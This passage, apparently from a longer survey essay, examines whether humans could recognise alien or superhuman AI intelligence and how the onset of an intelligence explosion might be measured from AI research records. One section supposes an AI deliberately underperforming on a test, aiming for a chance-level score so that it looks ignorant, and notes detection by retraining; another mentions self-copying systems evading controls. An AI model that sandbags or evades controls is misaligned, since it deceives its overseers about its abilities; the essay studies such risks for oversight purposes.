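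### Asking whether a system can become a lineage

The ant analogy suggests that human concepts could fail in a limited way. People could correctly classify a system as intelligent and have full access to its records, but still lack the concepts to understand what it was doing.

The pathogen analogy suggests an unusual kind of measurement failure. An observer may be right that a self-copying program is not intelligent, but still miss the danger by measuring intelligence instead of the program's ability to reproduce.

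Rana and Singh recommend that regulators ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as "How capable is this model?" Regulators would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether the copies keep its prompts, memories or code, and whether it has ways to change these. They would also check whether anything, such as profit or success at evading controls, favours some versions over others, and whether the system has access to outside tools such as web browsers and cloud computers. Developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry, because an outside regulator could not otherwise trace it.

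None of these checks requires anyone to decide whether the system thinks. Asking whether it is intelligent is the wrong test for a system of this kind, because a simple program that copied itself well might never pass. If selection later made the program's descendants intelligent enough to pass, there might already be too many copies to remove. But checks on reproduction could miss a single, highly intelligent system that never copied itself, the kind of AI that would put people in the position of Conitzer's ants.

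## The view that any real intelligence can be recognised

Conitzer worried that people might have no concept of an AI far above them, just as his ants have no concept of a human. Two well-known philosophical arguments imply that this could not happen, at least not completely. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that people could never be in a position to judge that someone else's concepts were radically different from their own. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that an observer can reliably predict by attributing them. If both are right, it is hard to see how there could be a mind that no observer could ever understand. Computer scientists have sought a similar result by defining intelligence without mentioning any particular body, senses or way of thinking.

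### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson asked whether two groups of speakers could have concepts so different that neither group could translate the other's language. One short argument that they could not is that any evidence that people cannot interpret an activity in their own language is also evidence that the activity is not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but found the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language.

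Davidson asked what an untranslatable activity would need in order to count as a language. One common answer was that its sentences must fit experience. Davidson argued that sentences that fit all possible experience are simply true, so an alien system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He then applied a test from the logician Alfred Tarski. Under this test, a theory of truth for German should imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. If people understand truth in a foreign language only through translation, they cannot use truth to identify a language that nobody can translate.

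Davidson also considered languages that people can translate only in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of boat. He may have mistaken one for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. An interpreter of a wholly unknown language has to choose between these two explanations with every sentence. The only way to begin is to assume that the speaker is right about most things, which Davidson called charity. An interpreter who starts like this can discover particular disagreements, but can never find that the speaker's beliefs are mostly alien.

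Perhaps small differences between languages could add up until translation fails. Davidson imagined that we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating it, and suggested that we would start to doubt our own translations of Saturnian. People who asked one AI system to explain another's messages would have the same problem. They would need an independent check, such as whether predictions based on the explanations came true.

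The history of Linear B, a script from ancient Crete and Greece, fits Davidson's view quite well. Archaeologists had little doubt that it was writing, and in 1952 Michael Ventris showed that it recorded an early form of Greek. By then they had been studying the tablets for about half a century. Davidson's argument concerns what people could interpret given unlimited time, but in a fast takeoff they would have months.

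The argument also applies only to language, so it does not help with a system that never says anything. And it limits what people could have good reason to judge, but does not rule out their failing to notice an intelligence. Hutter's outside observers, for example, take compressed messages for noise and never suspect that there are senders, so they do not judge that the senders have alien concepts.

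### Dennett on predicting an agent

Dennett's account does not require speech. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

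For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He saw that this might include too much. We could predict that the lectern in his lecture room will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world. But everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, so attributing the desire adds no predictive power. Attributing a desire to win to a chess computer adds a lot, because the computer may have dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can ignore the rest.

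Dennett also discussed the philosopher Robert Nozick's case of Martians who visit Earth and overlook human intelligence. They are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. A Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. To a Martian who did not think in terms of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic.

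In Dennett's view, Martians who predicted human behaviour from physics alone would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market is the same. The Martians could predict the actual movements but would not see that the others would have done just as well.

Dennett therefore allowed that a superior intelligence might fail to recognise us as agents. But he denied that it could lack the concept of an agent, because anyone who observes, theorises and communicates has to treat at least themselves and their fellows as having beliefs and desires. The same reasoning applies to people who study AI, who have the concept they need but might not think to use it.

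Using the intentional stance also requires a guess about what the agent wants. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires the agent ought to have, and for people he starts with desires such as survival, food and comfort. A machine need not have any of these. In losing chess, a chess variant, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. An observer who mistook a strong losing-chess program for an ordinary chess player would predict its moves badly and probably decide that it was hopeless.

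This kind of mistake becomes less likely as a system interacts with the world in more ways. Dennett noted that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is arbitrary to say that its states are about heat. But if engineers gave it eyes that could spot people shivering, taught it some geography and let it buy its own fuel, it could do hardly any other job, and there would be fewer sensible ways to interpret its states. An AI system that trades, writes and answers email should therefore be fairly easy to interpret. Hutter's insiders, who live in a virtual world and deal mostly with each other, would be much harder to interpret.

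### Roden's reply

The philosopher David Roden argued in *Posthuman Life* (2014) that nobody can know in advance what every agent must be like. By "posthumans" he means agents that arise from human technology but act independently of human society, and they could include AI systems. In a later essay, Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, set out the view he opposes:

1. All agents satisfy certain conditions.
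2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. Humans can therefore work out that all agents satisfy the conditions.
5. Posthumans, if there are any, will be agents, so they will satisfy them too.

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that any intelligence must meet, including using language and belonging to a community whose members ask for and give reasons. If one of these proposals were correct, it would limit how strange AI could become. Roden thinks none of the arguments for them succeeds.

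Roden argues, against Davidson and Dennett, that being interpretable "in principle" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the interpreter. If the interpreter is a human with today's abilities, the condition describes human limits, which agents elsewhere need not share. If it is an ideal interpreter, nobody knows what such a being could make sense of, so the condition excludes nothing. Roden calls their theories unilluminating rather than false, because they explain minds by appealing to another mind that they leave unexplained.

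*Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* uses one of Davidson's premises to describe an agent that nobody could interpret. A "hyperplastic" agent can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of itself and remain an agent that can do so. For example, if it dislikes the memories that the taste of milk brings back, it can find and remove the connection between the taste and the memories. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the two kinds of description. A hyperplastic agent that planned a physical change to itself therefore could not work out what it would believe afterwards. It could not even assume that it would keep a belief until it met contrary evidence, because its next change might delete the belief. Attributing beliefs and desires to the agent would not help it or us predict what it would do.

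The weak step in this argument is inferring "no reliable predictions" from "no strict laws". No strict law connects alcohol with bad decisions, but people predict the effect well enough. Roden answers that such rules of thumb depend on bodies that stay roughly the same, and a hyperplastic agent's body might not. Still, he supposes that the agent has an agenda and will not change itself in ways that defeat it. If the agenda were to keep a certain machine running, the machine would keep running through all the agent's changes, and an observer could notice that without attributing any beliefs to the agent. Roden later admitted in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours.

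The same essay discusses whether we can think of an agent that we could not recognise as one. If we cannot, agents are just whatever people happen to call agents. If we can, the concept of an agent covers things to which we could never apply it. This is less absurd than it sounds, since the concept of a murderer also covers murderers whom nobody ever suspects. But detectives know what evidence would convict an undiscovered murderer, and in Roden's case we would not know what to look for.

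Roden concludes that people can learn what posthumans are like only by making some or becoming some. A review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews inferred that people might not notice they were "crossing a bridge until we are on the other side looking back". Roden's argument does not require this conclusion. He shows that Davidson's and Dennett's theories cannot guarantee that people will recognise every agent. Whether people would recognise a particular AI system depends on the system, and at least the first such systems learn from human writing and do jobs people give them.

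### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. An IQ score would not do, because it only compares a person with a group. Some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and the average would change with every advance in technology. Their formula gives an absolute score:

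Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here, π is the agent's rule for choosing an action after any sequence of events. An environment, μ, is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

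The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that some human intelligence tests rely on it too. In Raven's matrices, people choose the next shape in a series, and the correct answer continues the simplest pattern.

Suppose that there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits, and two agents:

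| Environment | Weight | Agent A's success | Agent B's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 95% | 94% |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0% | 100% |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.2563 | 0.2547 |

Agent B has mastered a problem on which Agent A makes no progress, but this adds less than 0.001 to its score. Agent A scores higher because it is one percentage point better at the easiest problem.

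A defender could reply that complex environments far outnumber simple ones, and that Agent B would have won if it had mastered three 10-bit environments instead of one. But the weights of all environments sum to at most 1, so beyond some level of complexity, all the remaining environments together add almost nothing to the score. An AI system that went from managing a shop to managing a national economy might hardly change its score. Everitt and colleagues said that universal intelligence measures what matters for control, but a difference in the fourth decimal place between their scores would be little help in judging which of two systems could take over a country.

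The formula also sets an upper limit on intelligence. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights them as the formula does, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, but real agents could approach its score. As they got closer, even dramatic improvements would raise their scores by less and less.

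Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. An estimate of K can fall when somebody finds a shorter program. For example, a million digits of pi look random and seem to need a very long program until someone recognises them. But there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists, because some candidates run for ever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward".

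### Why the programming language matters

Because the weights depend on the programming language, changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, one language might have a built-in command for chess and another a built-in command for Go, so that chess takes 2 bits and Go takes 10 in the first language, and chess takes 10 and Go takes 2 in the second. An agent that plays perfect chess but no other game earns 0.25 for chess in the first language and less than 0.001 in the second. The scores are reversed for an agent that plays perfect Go but no other game.

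Mathematicians often treat this dependence as harmless because a program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. A system that only predicts a sequence will make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, which hardly matters in the long run.

But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent that acts has no such protection, because one mistake can be permanent. They described an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule, such as "always press the left button". If the agent breaks the rule even once, it never receives a reward again. In a language that makes this environment extremely simple, an agent that only presses the left button scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, designed for a different language, can score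 close to the minimum. The construction works for any rule that a computer can follow. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, was "entirely subjective".

Such a language is obviously contrived. Leike examined some proposals for requiring a natural one in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One could require, for example, that a short program be able to translate the language into some standard language, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments in universal intelligence but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Without that appeal, Legg and Hutter would need another reason for their weights.

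Russell's reply to Kelly seemed to avoid the problem of weights, since a system that is ahead on every relevant ability is ahead on any weighted average. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. Russell's argument still holds because it concerns only relevant abilities, and most of these environments are irrelevant to anything people care about. However, someone has to decide which environments are relevant, and the formula was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

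### Testing an agent of any kind

In 2010, the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test for any kind of agent, whether animal, human or machine, and however fast or slow. It replaces K with a complexity measure that includes running time and can therefore be computed. The agent begins with simple environments and little time in each. The environments then become more complex when it does well and simpler when it does badly. Rewards and penalties are balanced so that an agent acting at random should score about zero. The examiner can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more reliable score.

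A test that adapts like this is less likely to have a ceiling than an ordinary examination. It still needs rewards that the agent wants and signals that it can perceive, and an examiner who knows nothing about the agent may get both wrong. Legg and Hutter give the example of rats, which learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights would underestimate them. Nobody can tell a rat what the task is, so a rat that scores low may be unable to solve the problem or may not have discovered what the problem is. Legg and Hutter chose rewards for their own measure because a machine might not understand instructions either. Today's language models do understand instructions, which makes them easier to test than most of the agents these researchers had in mind.

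### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure based on results. One ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then divides the number that are at least as good as the one it achieved by the total. This gives the probability of doing as well by picking an outcome at random. The agent's optimisation power in bits is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability.

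For example, suppose a safe has ten switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings opens it. A burglar who wants the safe open and finds that setting has achieved the best outcome in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If four settings opened it, the chance of success at random would be 1 in 256, and the burglar would have shown only 8 bits.

The calculation needs a baseline as well as a preference. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what counts as a random try, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* answers it by assuming a default probability for each outcome. If the switches were so worn that they fell into the right setting by themselves half the time, the burglar's success would count as only 1 bit of optimisation.

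Yudkowsky thought that people judge AI against the wrong baseline. They take for granted whatever a person would find obvious, so a machine that does something obvious seems to have achieved nothing, even if a chimpanzee could never have done it. He suggested that this partly explains why people said AI had made no progress.

Preferences are a bigger difficulty. If the switches end up in a random setting, an observer can always claim that somebody wanted that setting, and award 10 bits. Yudkowsky's solution was to attribute a goal only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Suppose that the owner chooses a new combination at random every night, and a machine opens the safe every morning. A record of the switches takes 10 bits a day, or 300 bits for 30 days. An observer who knows the combinations can replace the record with the statement that the machine wants the safe open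 and can find out how to open it. If that statement takes 100 bits, it saves nothing in the first week but saves 200 bits over the 30 days.

If the combination never changed, the observer could say that the switches stay where they are, and attributing a desire to the machine would explain no more than attributing one to the lectern. Attributing a goal is useful when a system keeps reaching the same result by steps the observer could not have predicted.

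This test also has limits as a way of recognising great intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as bits of optimisation in a single domain. Another reader pointed out that even an unlikely result can be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one, although it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

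### What an observer still has to guess

These proposals make it unlikely that human concepts would fail completely. The concept of something that reliably reaches goals already covers slime moulds and Dennett's stockbroker, and it would cover Roden's self-altering agents if they stuck to an agenda. To recognise an alien intelligence, people need to guess what it wants and where to look for its successes, but they do not need a new concept.

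People usually assume that an AI system's goal is to do well on the tests they give it. Suppose a system takes a test of ten true-or-false questions, which has 1,024 possible answer sheets. If its goal is to answer correctly and it gets everything wrong, its optimisation power is zero, because every possible sheet is at least as good. If its goal is to answer incorrectly, the same sheet gives it an optimisation power of 10 bits. An attentive examiner would notice that the score was unusual, since a system that knew nothing would get about five answers right.

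But a system trying to seem ignorant would aim for five. Someone who guesses at random gets exactly five right about a quarter of the time, so the score would not look suspicious. A longer test would not help if the system kept getting half the answers right in no obvious pattern. The examiner would have to change the system's goal or find out what it knows by other means. Levin advises trying several different tools on an unfamiliar system, and developers have one that would not be available for a visiting Martian. They can retrain a copy of the system to answer a few questions correctly, then see whether its score on the others suddenly rises.

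## The view that the pace of progress can be measured directly

To test an unfamiliar system's intelligence, people have to guess what it wants and where it might succeed. They may be able to avoid these guesses if they only want to know whether an intelligence explosion has begun. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI development, and that development leaves records. A company can find out what share of its research humans still do, how much computing power a given result requires, and how many months pass between generations of systems. Someone with these records could follow the pace of progress without relying on a theory of intelligence.

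*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to AI research and development (R&D). It defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Applying this definition requires some way of counting a year's worth of advances, and most of the difficulties come from that requirement.

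### The feedback loop and what could slow it

Companies can improve AI with better hardware (more or faster chips) or better software (including data, algorithms and training methods). Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. As AI systems take over more of the research, the company in effect gains a larger workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge the workforce further.

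The AI workforce could be enormous. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be enough for 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for this estimate being ten times too high or too low, but even two million is far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

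This assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. (This is Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, not the philosopher Donald Davidson.)

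Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could keep the loop from accelerating progress. One is diminishing returns, since researchers find the easy ideas first and a larger workforce duplicates more of its own efforts. Research also needs data and computing power for experiments. If experiments have to grow in step with the models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion, but it might if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, however, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results.

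Tasks that AI cannot do are another friction. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its nine tenths would not speed it up further. Finally, some processes take time regardless of how many researchers there are. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on these frictions mixed and partly indirect, but think it is consistent with an explosion.

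In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once round the loop. He shows that progress can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, progress could still outpace any exponential, but it would never become infinite at a finite date. Generation time can be measured in weeks or months, so anyone who knew when each generation of systems started work could see whether the intervals were getting shorter.

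### Whether progress speeds up or fades

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Each software improvement lets the company run more AI researchers on the same machines, but the next improvement is harder to find. The balance between these effects depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

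Eth and Davidson explain this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that requires eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce grows. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster than the last. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would reach infinity after eight months.

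In general, each doubling of software requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. When *r* is 1.2, this comes to 0.89, so doublings get faster. When *r* is 0.8, it comes to 1.19, and they get slower. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time in months is as follows:

| Doublings of software | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
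|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 12 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 24 | 31.7 |
| 8 | 33.2 | 48 | 95.1 |

By the eighth doubling, runaway progress is about five years ahead of fading progress. After two doublings, it is less than two months ahead.

Measurements of software efficiency are too rough to distinguish an *r* of 1.2 from an *r* of 0.8. After one year, software would be about 4.4 times as efficient as at the start if *r* were 1.2, and about 3.6 times if *r* were 0.8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two estimates of how much AI software as a whole has been improving each year, 3.5-fold and tenfold.

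The early difference may be even smaller, because the formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) instead, where *p* reflects how much extra researchers help. Their median assumptions make *p* equal to 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 23 per cent, because researchers get in each other's way and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Two doublings would then take 11.8 months if *r* were 1.2 and 12.3 months if it were 0.8, a difference of about two weeks.

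An observer might see that something important was happening without being able to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. That depends on *r*, which does not determine how fast progress is at the start. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, with a range from two to 32. A jump of that size should be much easier to detect than a change in the length of successive doublings, unless automation happens so gradually that there is no jump.

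### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over their work by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in human research effort. Ho and Whitfill did this for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, all of which imply acceleration. But the 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes fading progress. Ho and Whitfill say that empirical work on the question has so far used flawed data and models.

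Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. That depends on *r* staying high and on the other frictions not slowing progress.

The historical data may not be a good guide to such a period. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field to represent research effort, which could make their estimate of *r* too high or too low. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years they studied, so some of the progress they attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs models after training.

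Davidson and Houlden's estimate relies heavily on judgement. They started with 1.4, a figure for image recognition. They doubled it because better training also makes systems more capable, then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 and again to 1.7 because computing power would stop growing in their scenario. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2, assuming that software research will have become harder by 2030. A modest error in any of these steps could move the estimate below 1, and their final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

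Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to make progress accelerate without more staff or computing power. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks, and calculate that for this to happen, each extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025, and the company's engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed to become about nine times as productive.

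Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, especially since they think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. But they think the gain per point has been increasing. An average over the whole period could therefore hide a threshold that the company crossed near the end.

### Recursive criticality

Most calculations of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a threshold that also applies while people still do some of it. It works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects. An epidemic grows when that number is above 1. Similarly, gains in AI's ability to do research grow from one generation of systems to the next when

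R = χ*a*/σ

is greater than 1. Here, *a* is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The remaining term, σ, is how quickly research becomes harder as the field advances.

Suppose a small improvement could make later research 6 per cent more productive but also makes the next step 2 per cent harder. If half of the gain reaches the next system, R is 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2, or 1.5, and improvements build on each other. If human reviewers can check only enough of the AI's work for a quarter of the gain to get through, R is 0.75 and the effect dies away, even though the AI is equally capable. Whether R exceeds 1 depends on the whole research system, including its people, computers and procedures, so a company does not cross that threshold at any particular level of intelligence.

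Speed is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has crossed the threshold. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, a company that spends more on staff and chips makes faster progress without changing R. A company that has just crossed the threshold might still look ordinary, because the effect starts small and each improvement takes time to feed into a new system. If that takes half a year and R is 1.5, an extra gain needs at least ten months to double, no matter how much research the company does.

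In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches the human level. This brief period above 1 still helps cut the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 13. Anyone who waited for human-level AI before checking whether progress was self-amplifying would miss the period when it was. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to forecast dates, and nobody has yet measured *a*, χ or σ directly.

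A group of companies can also cross the threshold when none of them has crossed it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of an improvement in its own next system and 0.4 in its rival's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each company has an R of 0.7, but together they have an R of 1.1. A regulator who inspected them separately would conclude that progress was dying away at both and miss that their combined progress was growing.

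Burtsev measures AI's research ability by the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, but does not present this as a universal measure of intelligence. Someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights, but the purpose of the measure can guide the choice, as it can for a consumer price index.

### Signs that an explosion has begun

Chan and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence for detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion. One is how far companies have automated their research, measured for example by the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. The other is the pace of progress, measured for example by improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed for a given result. They do not say what values would show that an explosion had begun, and in a note they call a precise definition of "onset" "tricky"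 and leave it for future work.

This is a serious gap if governments or companies want to use the evidence as a trigger for action. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could promise not to let AI push software progress beyond a set speed, perhaps five times the recent pace, without special precautions. A company could break that limit even if *r* were 0.8 and progress was about to fade. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which nobody could observe. They look instead for self-sustaining acceleration, which could begin while progress was still quite slow. Three observers could therefore agree on all the data but give three different dates for the onset, or one of them could say it never happened.

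The share of research done by AI also depends on what people count. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But in August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. Neither number measures how much faster the research went, since the remaining human work might still limit its speed.

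Efficiency figures can produce false alarms. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. An observer who saw only the first fall might think that an explosion had started when the spurt was almost over.

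### Data inside companies

All these methods require data that outsiders mostly do not have. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and could automate much of their research before anyone else noticed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Some thought a company would not want to help its competitors, or would get more value from its limited computing power by using it for its own research. Others disagreed because "holding a model back is expensive", as the founder of a start-up put it, and companies have to show investors that they are earning money.

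Companies publish some figures, but these can be hard to use. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this but could not find out what the share was. A hundredfold rise could be from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, which would hardly matter to the feedback loop, or from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, which would transform it.

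Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Companies would disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of *r*. They would also report how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how people supervise the AI systems. The strictest rules would apply to companies with the most advanced research systems. Auditors might work inside a company, as some nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

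Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to collect better data. A company could randomly vary how much staff and computing power each team gets, then compare their progress, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

These proposals would reduce access failure more for some people than for others. A government that received confidential reports might see an acceleration months before the public did. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured measures to increase transparency, but opinion was split on whether governments should set limits that AI companies must not cross.

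### Gains in unexpected places

Even complete records would mostly describe kinds of work that people already recognise as research. Suppose thousands of AI agents found a better way to divide tasks and share what they had learned. The group might become much more capable without writing a new algorithm or running an experiment, and people might not think to count the change as a research contribution. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI could discover radically new ways to make progress.

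Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are less vulnerable to this problem. Cunningham and colleagues explain that analysts usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement in AI's abilities that growth in computing power does not account for. The result would therefore include a gain from an unknown source, provided that the tests detected it, but would not identify the source. Progress due to better data from human contractors would look the same as progress due to AI, and only the latter would be evidence of the feedback loop.

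Many models of the loop measure computational efficiency because intelligence is difficult to measure, so Ord says that they really describe an "efficiency explosion". Like Hutter's speed explosion, this could give a company more AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent, so these models are less suited to describing gains in the quality of the researchers' ideas. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

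The records also might not show a rapid rise in an ability that has little to do with building AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad abilities that affect the rest of the economy. The reverse is also possible. If a new training method suddenly made AI far more persuasive but no better at research, there would be no feedback loop, and neither R nor *r* would have to change. This would not be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but a government could still be badly unprepared for it.

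## Whether people can recognise results they cannot follow

Records of AI research can show how much work the systems do, but someone still has to judge its quality. Hutter thought outsiders would eventually be unable to tell the activity of more intelligent minds from noise. Others reply that people can recognise an intelligence by what it achieves, even if they cannot follow its methods. Some evidence on this point came in 2026, when AI systems settled mathematical questions that people had long failed to answer, in one case with an argument that nobody could read.

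### Finding and checking

Someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order will find 89 on the 24th division. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the length of the numbers. If the two primes had a hundred digits each, trying primes in order would take far longer than the age of the universe, while a phone could still do the multiplication instantly. A person can therefore be certain that the factors are right without knowing how anyone found them.

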